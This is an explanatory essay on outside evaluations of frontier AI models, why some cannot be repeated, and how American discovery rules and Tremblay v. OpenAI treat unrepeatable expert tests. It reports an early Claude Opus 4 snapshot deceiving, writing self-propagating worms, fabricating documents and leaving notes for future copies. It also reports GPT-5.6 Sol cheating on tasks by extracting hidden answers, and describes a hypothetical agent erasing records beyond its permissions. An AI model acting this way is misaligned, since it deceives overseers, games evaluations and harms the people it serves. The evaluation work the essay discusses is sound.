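# Access to and disclosure of third-party AI model evaluation results

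## Outside tests of AI models and why some cannot be repeated

In a third-party evaluation, someone outside the company that built an AI model tests or reviews the model or the company's claims about its safety. Some of these tests measure what a model can do, such as write long pieces of software or break into a computer network, while others examine how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the leading AI companies increasingly rely on such tests to judge a model's risks before release.

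Outside tests of AI models often cannot be repeated, because the evaluator had a version of the model, or permission to run tests, that nobody else will get. Other researchers then cannot check a surprising result by rerunning the experiment, as they would in most sciences. Readers have to rely on the evaluator's report and on whoever decides how much of it is published.

The terms for this work overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for anything that measures or characterizes a model or the organization behind it, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. It reserves "audit" for a systematic examination that gives outsiders assurance that a company's statements are accurate or that the company meets a standard. Few outside tests of AI models meet that definition. METR, an evaluator discussed often below, said in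 *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, that it did not intend to claim that it had audited anything.

### Who takes part

The developer trains the model and controls all access to it before release. The evaluator runs the test. The commissioning party arranges the evaluation and usually receives the results first. This is most often the developer, but it can also be a government or one side in a lawsuit.

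METR is a nonprofit that studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It relies on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access that they provide. METR's *Updates* page for the autumn of 2026 lists a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, reviews of sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and a three-week attempt by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research to find holes in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Apollo Research is a safety group that tests models for deception and sabotage. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release.

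Many other people may want the report. Customers and insurers want to know whether a product is safe to rely on, and regulators want to know whether the developer has followed the rules. An opponent in court may want to attack the result. Other evaluators may want to check the method or build on it, and the public also has a stake. None of them normally has a say in the terms. Brundage and colleagues, surveying the field as of December 2025, found that most evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has. The few with more access work under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see. Developers can strongly influence when such work happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

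### How access runs out

Charnock and colleagues use "stable access" to mean that an evaluator can keep using the same model after newer versions have superseded it. They consider this important for independent replication. Without it, access is non-repeatable because nobody can later obtain the same version, permission or conditions.

Some tests cannot be repeated because of how models are normally developed. A company saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and outside evaluators usually have to start testing before the final one exists. When the company replaces or deletes the checkpoint they tested, their findings apply to a model that customers will never use.

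Safeguards are another reason some tests cannot be repeated. To learn what a model can do, evaluators often need a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, sometimes called "helpful-only". In 2026, for example, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Developers have good reason not to release such versions publicly. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety report that comes with the model), Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons.

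Permissions also expire, often quickly. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR says its standard test of a new model takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to set up access, tune the software around the model, run each task six times and then check suspicious runs by hand. An evaluator with only a few days has to shorten some of these steps and cannot fix mistakes once access ends.

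Finally, a model can change while its name stays the same, so a later tester may believe they are repeating an earlier test when they are testing a different system.

Several of these causes affected METR's test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version during a limited window in March 2026. It estimated the model's "50% time horizon", the length of computing task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long human experts take. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a human that long, and METR called measurements in this range unstable. An evaluator with longer tasks might have narrowed the interval, but only with access to the same early version.

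On April 7 Anthropic gave a restricted group of partners a much stronger version, also called Mythos Preview. Some commentators argued that the model was hardly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and others that it was a major advance. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes part of this disagreement to the shared name. On hacking benchmarks the early version was very close to GPT-5.5, while Epoch put the April version about seven months ahead of the trend, against about three for GPT-5.5. Epoch wrote that the sceptics "weren't necessarily wrong", since they were talking about the earlier model. METR avoided this confusion by marking its own estimate "early" when adding it to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its public page of results, on May 8.

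In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that outside testers had given an early snapshot of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. The snapshot rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for the previous model. Severe time limits restricted the number of experiments, so Anthropic described the results as a lower bound. Nobody outside the company can now find out how much better that snapshot would have done with more experiments.

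In the second example, Anthropic contracted with Apollo Research in 2025 to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Anthropic published Apollo's summary in the Claude 4 system card. Apollo found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

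Anthropic largely agreed with the findings. It explained that this snapshot was far too ready to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and that most of Apollo's scenarios used system prompts telling it to pursue a goal "at any cost". The company had accidentally left a dataset that dealt with harmful system prompts out of training. It made several corrections and released a later version, but had no results from Apollo's tests on that version. Based on its own similar scenarios, it believed the released version behaved roughly like other models already in use.

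### Exact repetition and an equivalent test

An exact repetition uses the same checkpoint with the same instructions, tools, tasks and scoring. The results may still differ, since a model can answer the same prompt in different ways. An equivalent test changes some of these conditions but still answers the question the original was meant to answer.

The evidence needed depends on the question. Anthropic's own scenarios are relevant to whether the Claude Opus 4 that customers received schemes against its users, and any outsider with an account could have written more. But only a test of the early snapshot can show whether Apollo judged that snapshot correctly. Showing that Anthropic's corrections fixed what Apollo had found would require running Apollo's scenarios on both versions, and Anthropic had no such comparison. It did compare early snapshots with the final model on its own test, in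 which system prompts asked the model to deceive users, for instance by selling them sham medical products. The early snapshots complied almost every time, and the final model complied far less often, in line with earlier Claude models.

Investigations after an incident depend heavily on exact repetition because they concern what one particular model did. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR's list of what outside investigators would need includes the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and read complete transcripts.

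The transcripts also matter because some checks need no access to the model. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, and counting cheating as success gave over 270. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. They differ because of how METR scored the runs, so someone with the transcripts could judge the scoring without querying the model. Outsiders can also look for calculation errors without the model if they have the analysis code and raw data. METR makes both available, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its own statistical method that had affected its published measurements. Once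 a model is no longer available, records of this kind may be all that is left to check.

### Reasons to open results and reasons to keep them closed

Two arguments about disclosure depend on whether a test can be repeated. Under the uniqueness rationale, a party who made an observation that nobody else can make again should have to share it. American courts apply a version of this when an expert has tested something that the other side can no longer examine. Under the duplicability rationale, results may stay closed because anyone who doubts them can run an equivalent test.

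Both arguments depend on whether a test can be repeated, which the developer partly controls. If a company deletes a checkpoint, earlier observations of it cannot be repeated. A company that tells others to run their own test may also be the only one able to grant the access they need, which weakens the duplicability rationale. That rationale is strongest when anyone can still use the model and it has not changed since the test. Neither argument settles how much should be disclosed, because other interests weigh both for and against disclosure.

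The most obvious reason for openness is that it lets others check the evaluator, and the GPT-5.6 Sol figures show how much can depend on a single scoring decision. Public safety is another reason for openness. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. A finding shared only with the developer can still lead to a fix, but customers, and other developers whose models may have the same fault, get no warning.

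Trade secrets are one reason companies limit disclosure and access. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic argued that human researchers, not AI, had produced the model's unusual jump in capability. The company called this its most direct piece of evidence and the one it was least able to substantiate in public, because the details were research-sensitive, so it gave them to outside reviewers instead. Even modest access can expose a secret. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out details of its design.

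They believe that companies can contain most of these risks with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and similar controls used in other industries. Evaluators also take their own precautions. METR, for example, sorts what it knows into six levels, from public to internally siloed, as described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). In August 2026, METR disclosed that someone had stolen one of its access keys. It said that the key gave access only to public models and that it believed no sensitive information had leaked.

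Some details are dangerous to publish, whoever owns them, because a full account of how an evaluator got past a model's safeguards, or of how the model helped with a pathogen, could serve as instructions. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical, biological and nuclear threats for this reason. That danger justifies withholding methods much more than conclusions. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deployment, about as damaging a conclusion as an evaluator can reach, without revealing dangerous instructions, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days after the model's release.

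Companies mostly do not have to invite outside evaluators, and some would stop if every invitation meant full publication. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR let any participating company withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, explaining that its work depends on good relations with these companies. This arrangement gives evaluators access that the public would otherwise not benefit from, but it also gives companies leverage over evaluators that no confidentiality rule requires.

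### Four questions about any outside test

A review of an outside test should first establish whether anyone could repeat it exactly or run an equivalent test, and whether the transcripts and scores survive. METR's work on early Mythos Preview could not be repeated exactly, but partners with access to the April model could have run an equivalent test on it.

Access to evaluation results is rarely all or nothing. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. Summaries can be very short. Anthropic's overview of its findings on automated AI research for Mythos 5 gave METR's external testing one sentence, describing it as consistent with the company's own conclusion.

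A developer may have the right to approve an evaluator's report, which lets it block publication of all or part of it, or only the right to redact non-public facts. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions, but it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that were based on non-public information.

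The last question is what rights the evaluator had, including how deep its access went and how long it lasted, whether it could keep its records, and whether it could publish on its own or at least say that something was missing. These rights are often the hardest to discover from outside. The public learned of Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 from a document that Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic did not state in its account of the test whether Apollo could have published that advice without the company's consent.

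## American court rules on expert tests that cannot be repeated

In discovery, the stage before a civil trial, each side can generally make the other hand over relevant information unless it is privileged, like a client's confidential talks with a lawyer. Since 1970, a rule in American federal courts has given extra protection to tests by experts whom one side hires for a case but does not plan to call as witnesses. The opponent can get the results only if it has no practical way to learn the same thing itself. Judges have therefore had to decide many times whether a test can be repeated, and what should follow if it cannot.

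### How the rule works

The rule is Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(4)(D), which older decisions cite under its former number, 26(b)(4)(B). *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the current text and the neighbouring rules.

A party that hires an expert to testify must disclose a signed report containing all the expert's opinions, the facts or data behind them and the expert's fee. The opponent can then question the expert under oath in a deposition. A party may also hire a consulting expert to help it prepare, without expecting that expert to testify. The opponent ordinarily may not use written questions or a deposition to find out what a consulting expert knows or thinks. This protection covers facts as well as opinions, so the opponent usually cannot get the consultant's raw measurements either.

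There are two exceptions, one for medical examinations and one for "exceptional circumstances", when the party seeking the information has no practicable way to get facts or opinions on the same subject elsewhere. Because the alternative only has to be "on the same subject", an equivalent test is normally good enough, and a party has no right to a consultant's results just because that particular test was the only one of its kind.

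The party that wants the results must prove exceptional circumstances, which is hard to do. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al.*, McCormick (2022) applied a Delaware rule with matching language and noted that courts consider the standard stricter than the one for work product. Work product is material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, and an opponent can obtain it by showing substantial need and undue hardship. Florida's rule is also almost identical. Courts there have often required evidence rather than a lawyer's assertions, according to *Overcoming Consulting (Non-Testifying) Expert Privilege*, a guide from the law firm Rumberger.

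A party that obtains the results must normally pay the consultant for the time spent responding, and pay the other side a fair share of what the work cost. The rule's drafting committee explained in its notes (reprinted in U.S. Code, 2011) that these payments address the complaint that one side would otherwise benefit from the other's expert for free. But offering to pay does not by itself entitle a party to the results.

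The opponent may not know that a test took place. Parties that withhold other protected documents generally have to list them in a "privilege log". *The Strange Rules Governing Non-Testifying Litigation Consultants* (2003), by the law firm McGuireWoods, calls consulting experts the one remarkable exception to this preference for disclosure. In *Kendall Lakes Towers Condominium Association, Inc. v. Pacific Insurance Company, Limited* (2011), the Southern District of Florida held that consultants did not have to produce a log. According to the committee's notes, a party that makes a proper showing can require the other side to name the consultants it has formally hired, but not those it consulted informally.

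Courts generally accept two situations as exceptional, and often quote McKenna and Ellis (1997), in *Bank Brussels Lambert v. Chase Manhattan Bank, N.A.*, for both. In the first, the opponent's expert can no longer observe what the consultant examined because it has disappeared or changed. In the second, the opponent could repeat the work, but only at a cost that judges call "judicially prohibitive".

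In late 1991, lenders to an oil company called AroChem discovered that its inventories were worth much less than it had reported. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen spent about 10,000 hours reviewing AroChem's books, while several other parties had unlimited, unsupervised access to the same files. The lenders later sued a Swiss bank, which wanted to question Andersen. The bank already had the surviving files and Andersen's own documents, but people had probably rearranged the files and may have lost or altered some of them, and reconstructing AroChem's finances from scratch would have cost too much. Ellis, a magistrate judge, ordered Andersen to answer questions on 96 subjects, and McKenna upheld the order.

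### Reports of medical examinations

Under Rule 35, a court may order a person whose physical or mental condition is in dispute to undergo an examination if the other side shows good cause. The order must specify who will carry out the examination, when, where and how. The person examined is entitled to the report on request, without having to show exceptional circumstances. The report must set out the examiner's findings, diagnoses, conclusions and test results, and come with any earlier reports on the same condition.

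If the examined person's side asks for the report, it must give the other side, on request, any similar reports it holds, including those of later examinations. The person also gives up any privilege over testimony about examinations of the same condition. These rules also apply to examinations that the parties arrange by agreement, unless they agree otherwise.

This arrangement fits the uniqueness rationale well. An examination records someone's condition on one day, and no other doctor can later see the person in that state. The person also had to cooperate with an examiner chosen for the other side's purposes. A judge in the District of Delaware, considering whether a party may use an expert that its opponent hired, noted that one court had given weight to this cooperation. In that case, the opponent had asked the plaintiff to consent to an examination, so she could reasonably rely on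 being able to use the expert who performed it.

### When the other side can run its own test

On May 5, 1988, a catalytic cracking unit exploded at Shell's refinery in Norco, Louisiana, and the first lawsuit was filed the same day. A day later the two sides agreed that the plaintiffs' experts could inspect, measure and photograph the unit. The experts had 15 days of access over the next four weeks, and Shell preserved the material they tagged. Shell then ran metallurgical and chemical tests at its own research facility. The plaintiffs' experts watched some of these tests. The plaintiffs asked for the results, estimating that repeating the work would cost $230,000 to $315,000.

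In *Adams v. Shell Oil Co.*, usually known as *In re Shell Oil Refinery*, Mentz (1990) refused the plaintiffs' request for test results because they could still test the same material at their own expense. The plaintiffs had cited an earlier dispute between two brewers in which the judge ordered one side to explain the shorthand codes in its computer model. Mentz replied that in the brewers' case an expert who was due to testify had relied on the model, and the other side needed the codes only to check his conclusions. The Shell plaintiffs wanted the results to avoid paying for tests, which Mentz called a "free ride".

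In a law review comment titled *In Re Shell Oil Refinery*, Clayton (1991) reads the decision as holding that great expense alone is not enough. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a prohibitive cost can be exceptional, but the facts of the cases may explain the difference. In the AroChem case, the Swiss bank faced a huge bill and also had files that were no longer in their original state. The Shell plaintiffs had the original material, and Mentz did not ask whether they could afford to test it.

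Shell first submitted reports from two employees it expected to call as expert witnesses, but later decided not to call them. Mentz allowed the change because the deadline for naming witnesses had not passed. A party can therefore see what an expert finds before deciding whether to use the expert as a witness or a consultant.

An opponent's refusal to cooperate is not enough to make the circumstances exceptional either. In an environmental lawsuit against several companies, the Kalamazoo River Study Group unsuccessfully argued that it was. One of the companies, Rock-Tenn, had hired a consultant to audit its plant in Otsego, Michigan. Rock-Tenn refused to let the Study Group inspect the plant or to split its samples, which means giving the other side part of each sample to test for itself.

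Bell (1998), in *Kalamazoo River Study Group v. Rockwell International*, upheld a magistrate judge's decision to keep the audit closed. Under Rule 34, a party can ask to enter an opponent's property and take samples, and can ask the court to compel access if the opponent refuses. The Study Group had never used this procedure, nor had it shown that evidence had disappeared or that its own tests would cost too much. Its argument would have been much stronger if a judge had denied a motion for access.

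A more recent case shows how strong the protection is when the product is still available. *District Court Declines to Order Production of Test Results Referenced in Complaint* (2025), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, describes a patent dispute between E5 and Premiere Concrete Admixtures. E5 alleged in its complaint that tests had found silica particles of a forbidden size in one of Premiere's products. The judge refused Premiere's request for the results, even though E5 had used them to start the lawsuit. E5 intended to rely on other tests at trial, which Premiere would be able to examine. Premiere could presumably also have tested its own product, though the judge did not base the ruling on that.

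### When the thing tested has changed

The result is different when one side's expert examines the evidence first and changes it. Rumberger's guide describes *Cooper v. Meridian Yachts* (2008), in which one side's experts were the first to examine an allegedly faulty lift and took parts of it apart. The other side could never see the lift as it had been, and the court found exceptional circumstances.

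Courts sometimes order disclosure of only part of a consultant's file in these cases. After a warehouse fire in Florida, one consultant had the only photographs of an area that had since changed. An appeals court let the other side obtain the photographs but not question him, because witnesses who were going to testify had been equally able to gather the rest of the information. In *Kendall Lakes*, a dispute over property damage, the plaintiff said that the insurer's consultants had been first on the scene. The judge ordered the consultants to hand over photographs and records of their observations and measurements, but not their opinions. The plaintiff's own experts had also inspected the site and could form their own opinions.

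Posner (1996), in *Braun v. Lorillard Incorporated*, dealt with evidence that testing had destroyed. Norman Braun had smoked Kent cigarettes in the 1950s, when their filters contained crocidolite asbestos. He later developed mesothelioma, a cancer that this kind of asbestos commonly causes, and died during a lawsuit against the manufacturers, which Sara Lee Braun continued as executor of his estate. Her experts tested sections of his lungs by the standard methods, which used up the tissue, and found no asbestos. Her lawyers then went to a scientist who normally tested building materials, and his method gave a positive result. The trial judge excluded that result because the scientist knew nothing about testing lung tissue, and ordered the plaintiff to give the defendants the negative results.

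The plaintiff's lawyers had told the defendants beforehand that they could run an equivalent test on their own samples of the lung tissue, because any fibres would be spread evenly through the lungs. But the defendants' experts found no fibres either, and the lawyers then stopped saying that the fibres would be evenly spread, since this would have implied that there were none anywhere. Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, upheld the order. If the fibres might be unevenly spread, tests on one piece of lung could not show what had been in another, so the defendants could learn about the destroyed pieces only from the plaintiff's results.

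### Hiring experts until one agrees

Posner admitted that keeping consultants' work closed "invites shopping for favorable expert witnesses and facilitates the concealment of negative test results". He thought this was irrelevant, because the exception is narrow and the destruction of the tissue was enough to meet it.

Schwartz (1990), in *Coates v. AC & S, Inc.*, treated shopping for experts as an exceptional circumstance in itself. Charles Coates had died, allegedly of mesothelioma, and experts for both sides received samples of his tissue. The defendants sent their samples to several experts who would not testify, and the plaintiff asked for those experts' reports. The defendants argued that disclosing the reports would interfere with their right to choose a trial strategy. Schwartz replied that the goal of litigation is to find the truth, not to reward the best strategy.

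Mesothelioma is hard to diagnose, and Schwartz feared that each side would keep sending out samples until it found an expert with a firm, favourable view. The jury would then see one expert on each side and conclude that specialists were evenly divided, even if most of those consulted had been unable to decide. The plaintiff had tissue and could commission a diagnosis, but could learn only from the defendants how many of their experts had failed to reach one.

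Schwartz also drew on Rule 35. Doctors who took part in a court-ordered autopsy would have to disclose their conclusions, and he saw no reason to treat experts who received tissue by post differently. He ordered that whenever either side sent a sample to an expert, the other could obtain the results or question the expert. If the expert was not going to testify, the other side would also have to pay for preparing the report.

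This ruling is much broader than the one in *Braun*. A party can shop for experts in almost any case that depends on them, so Schwartz's reasoning, applied consistently, would leave little of the protection. The ruling has also had less influence than *Shell*, which the same court decided in the same year. One legal database lists 39 later cases that cite *Shell* and five that cite *Coates*. In another 1990 dispute over specimens, *Beadle v. Celotex Corp.*, the Supreme Court of Louisiana chose a more modest remedy. It told the trial judge to protect the specimens and limit how many experts could examine them, which reduces shopping without disclosing anyone's results.

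Still, Schwartz identified a problem that physical access does not solve. If a developer commissioned five evaluations and published only the most reassuring one, an outsider with full access to the model could repeat and confirm that evaluation without learning about the other four.

### Reasons for the protection

The best known reason for the rule is to prevent free riding. If parties could routinely get their opponents' expert work, they would have less incentive to do their own. This reasoning applies only if the opponent could have done the work, and the *Braun* defendants could not once the tissue no longer existed. If the opponent pays a share of the fees, much of the unfairness also disappears. The objection is still strong when the opponent had a chance to inspect the evidence and did not take it. In a Florida construction case cited in Rumberger's guide, the court found no exceptional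 circumstances where the other side had been free to enter the building, take photographs and make notes.

A different reason is that people should be able to ask for advice without being punished for it. McCormick quotes a leading treatise on federal procedure, which warns that parties will be reluctant to consult experts if they may have to "live or die" by what the first one says. This concern is just as strong when no tissue is left to retest, because a plaintiff who has to hand over negative results is still worse off for having asked.

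The uniqueness rationale therefore does not resolve this concern, and courts that order disclosure have decided that something else matters more. The best defence of their choice is that a party can often avoid the risk by splitting samples, preserving part of the material or letting the opponent's experts watch. Shell kept the refinery material and let the plaintiffs' experts watch some of its tests, and its results were not disclosed. When the only sample is too small to divide, a party may be unable to take these steps, and the threat of disclosure could discourage it from testing at all. Releasing only the measurements, as in *Kendall Lakes*, limits this harm.

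Some judges also worry about the experts themselves. McKenna considered whether the order against Andersen would make experts less willing to work as consultants, and thought it would not, because Andersen's role was so unusual. The Delaware judge mentions the risk of prejudice when one side calls an expert the other side originally hired. That risk is a reason to keep the consultant off the witness stand, but it has little to do with handing over test data.

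The Mentz court extended the protection to a company's own employees partly because doing so encourages companies to study their accidents, which improves public safety. This argument is good as long as the company acts on what it finds, but it is weaker if the company also controls the only evidence, because nobody else can tell whether it acted.

### A deleted checkpoint

These decisions can apply to AI, as in this invented example. A freight company uses an AI agent to manage its bookings. The agent erases two years of records, and the company sues the developer. The developer's lawyers hire a non-testifying consultant to study the checkpoint the agent was running on, and she tests it for several days. A week later the developer deletes the checkpoint, and the freight company asks for her results.

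The results are initially protected from disclosure because the developer's lawyers hired the consultant for the lawsuit. Rule 35 does not apply, since it concerns the condition of people. But the freight company has a strong argument for exceptional circumstances, because its own experts can never run that checkpoint, just as the *Braun* defendants could never test the destroyed tissue. A judge would probably order the developer to hand over the consultant's prompts, settings, transcripts and scores. Her opinion on why the agent erased the records might well remain protected.

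The deletion could also get the developer into trouble under Rule 37(e), which applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it did not take reasonable steps to do so, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. The court can then order measures to cure the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, the court can presume that the information was unfavourable or even enter judgment against the party. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would plausibly count as electronic information. The consultant's transcripts might be the closest replacement, which gives the developer a reason to offer them.

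If the freight company's consultant had run the tests instead, and the developer had then deleted the checkpoint, the developer would have a weak claim to the results because it had the model first and chose not to keep it.

If the developer keeps the weights, the freight company can ask under Rule 34 to test the model itself. If the developer refuses, the company has to ask a judge to compel access, which the Kalamazoo River Study Group failed to do. The judge can protect trade secrets by, for example, setting the time and place of the tests. After *Shell*, having to spend a few hundred thousand dollars on its own tests would probably not entitle the company to the consultant's results. The company would also need the agent's instructions, tools and surrounding software as they were on the night of the accident. It can request these separately as ordinary business records. If the developer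 has not kept them, the company's position is closer to that of the Swiss bank, which had AroChem's files but not in their original state.

**If only the consultant's transcripts survive**, they are like the photographs of the warehouse, because the freight company's expert could rescore them and reach different conclusions. A judge would therefore have good reason to release the transcripts but little reason to release the consultant's opinions. Unlike a photograph, a transcript records only the model's responses to the questions the consultant chose, and nobody can now ask the model any others. The freight company might also have logs of the agent's normal work, which are open to ordinary discovery because nobody made them for the lawsuit. If the logs show clearly what happened that night, the company will find it harder to argue that it needs the consultant's results.

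**If a similar model is on sale**, access to the consultant's results depends on what is in dispute. Tests of the current model may be enough to show that the developer's models tend to exceed their permissions, and the consultant's results would then probably stay closed. Those tests would be much less useful for explaining why one particular checkpoint erased the records. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4, for instance, responded very differently to harmful system prompts than the released model did. The developer might be tempted to argue that the current model is close enough when the freight company asks for the consultant's results, and then that it is too different when the company's tests go badly for the developer. The plaintiff's lawyers in *Braun* changed their position in much the same way and lost the protection as a result.

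### Experts hired for other purposes

The rule covers only experts whom a party hires because it is in a lawsuit or expects one. The committee's notes exclude experts who learned the facts by taking part in the events or observing them, and courts treat those people as ordinary witnesses. If no one has filed a suit yet, Ellis required "more than a remote possibility" of one.

The same person can be protected from questioning on some subjects and not on others. A second opinion in *Adams v. Shell Oil Co.* (Mentz, 1990) concerned ten employees who had joined the company's investigation after the explosion. The plaintiffs could question them about what they had learned in their regular jobs, but not about what they had learned as investigators.

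Using a consultant's work outside the courtroom can also end the protection. In 2022 Elon Musk's side gave data scientists a live feed of Twitter's public accounts, then cited their preliminary analysis as a reason for abandoning his agreement to buy the company. McCormick ordered his side to hand over the analyses. She held that the scientists were witnesses to the events in dispute, even though their contracts described them as experts assisting Musk's lawyers. She also found the circumstances exceptional, because Twitter could have run its own analysis of the data it had supplied but would not have learned from it what Musk had relied on. E5, whose test results stayed protected, had used its consultant's work only to prepare its complaint.

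An evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research that tests a model before release is normally an ordinary witness, because the developer is preparing to release a product rather than preparing for a lawsuit. If a lawsuit follows, the parties can demand the evaluator's report and records under the general rules of discovery, as long as these are relevant and the burden of producing them is proportionate. A court can still restrict who sees trade secrets. Studies with both a business and a legal purpose are harder to classify, as the litigation over Capital One's data breach showed. Tests that lawyers run themselves, like those in the copyright suit *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, fall under the work-product rule.

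These rules help only the parties to a lawsuit. Customers, other evaluators and the public cannot use Rule 26 to see a test of a model that no longer exists. Their access depends on what the developer and the evaluator agreed to publish, and on whether a regulator can require more.

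## Tremblay v. OpenAI: one side's chatbot tests in a copyright suit

In 2023 several groups of American authors, among them the novelists Paul Tremblay and Michael Chabon and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued OpenAI in a federal court in California. They alleged that the company had trained ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their lawyers had asked ChatGPT to summarize the books and attached some of the answers to the complaint as evidence that OpenAI had copied the text. OpenAI then demanded the answers the lawyers had left out.

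Two judges of the same court disagreed about whether OpenAI should get the rest of the results. The judge who refused did so to protect the lawyers' thinking. She did not decide that OpenAI could learn the same thing from its own tests, although the duplicability rationale seems to fit this case easily because OpenAI runs ChatGPT and could ask it about the same books as often as it liked.

### What OpenAI asked for

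OpenAI wanted details of the accounts the authors' lawyers had used, every prompt and output from their tests, and any documentation of their methods. The authors offered the full conversations behind the summaries in the complaint, but withheld the account settings and the "negative" results, which did not support their case. According to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI complained that it was getting "only their preferred, cherry-picked results".

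The account names might also have let OpenAI find the missing tests on its own servers, where it stores many of its users' conversations.

### Fact work product and opinion work product

Zolner and Farrior (2025), in *Uncharted Waters*, explain the two levels of protection for work product that both judges applied.

To obtain the other side's fact work product, meaning the factual material it gathered for the case, a party must show that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot get a substantial equivalent another way without undue hardship.

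Opinion work product contains a lawyer's mental impressions, conclusions, opinions or legal theories. To obtain it, the opponent must show that the lawyer's thinking is itself an issue in the case and that the need for the material is compelling, not just substantial, which rarely happens.

A party can waive, or lose, either kind of protection by revealing the material or relying on it in the case. The rule is meant to stop a party from unfairly using part of its work against its opponent while keeping the rest secret. Judges often have to decide how much of the undisclosed material a waiver covers.

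### The order of June 2024 and the reversal

Robert Illman, a magistrate judge who handles disputes before trial, granted OpenAI's request on June 24, 2024. The passages reprinted in eDiscovery Today's *Prompts and Outputs Must Be Produced, Court Rules* (2024) give two grounds. He first found that account settings and negative results were closer to "bare facts" than to legal opinions, and thought the authors exaggerated how much these would reveal about their lawyers' strategy. He also held that, even if he was wrong about this, the authors had waived protection for the other results by putting a large subset of them in their complaint.

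Illman also rejected the argument that OpenAI could "simply interrogate ChatGPT" itself. OpenAI could not replicate the lawyers' results without their settings and exact wording, and running its own tests would not help it scrutinize theirs. He thought the negative results might be useless to the authors' claims but were plainly relevant to OpenAI's defence.

The authors objected to the order, and District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín set it aside on August 8. She considered the prompts opinion work product because lawyers had written them and they contained the lawyers' ideas about how to question ChatGPT. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) also reprints her reasoning on waiver. She reasoned that the authors had given up protection for what they put in the complaint, but that extending the waiver to other opinion work product required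 a compelling need, which OpenAI had asserted but not supported.

She said Illman found waiver because he had classified the material as factual. His order had also addressed the possibility that it was not, so later summaries that mention only the classification leave out half of his reasoning. The second ground probably would not have been enough to uphold the order, though, because he never found that the lawyers' thinking was at issue or that OpenAI's need was compelling.

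A lawyer's choice of questions can reveal her theory of the case even when the answers are harmless. The law firm McGuireWoods (2024) compares this to an older doctrine under which courts often protect a lawyer's selection of documents, though the documents are unprotected. If a lawyer asked ChatGPT about one chapter 40 times, the other side could guess that she considered that chapter the most important.

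This reasoning is much weaker for the account settings and for the number of times the lawyers ran a prompt they had already published. Neither judge separated these from the rest, but the judge in *Kendall Lakes* released a consultant's photographs and measurements while withholding the opinions.

### The same dispute over The New York Times and Claude

The New York Times was suing OpenAI in Manhattan at the same time, alleging that ChatGPT would reproduce Times articles with "minimal prompting". OpenAI answered that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, according to PYMNTS's *New York Times Says OpenAI 'Hacking' Claim is 'Bizarre'*. The Times's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that OpenAI could only know this if it was tracking what users typed.

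OpenAI cited Illman's order in New York. On August 9, 2024, one day after the reversal, the Times told the judge there that the order no longer stood (Mealey's, *New York Times Says Judge Nixed Ruling OpenAI Cites*, 2024).

At a hearing that September, OpenAI asked for the newspaper's "failed attempts". The Times's lawyer, Katherine Peaslee, said that the newspaper would not rely on them and that what mattered was how an average person uses ChatGPT. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the request on the spot, according to Courthouse News' *Newspaper publishers hash out discovery with OpenAI, Microsoft in copyright suit*. In an October order in *Authors Guild, et al. v. OpenAI Inc., et al*, Wang (2024) denied a motion for prompts and outputs from the newspaper's investigation "without prejudice", meaning OpenAI could ask again later.

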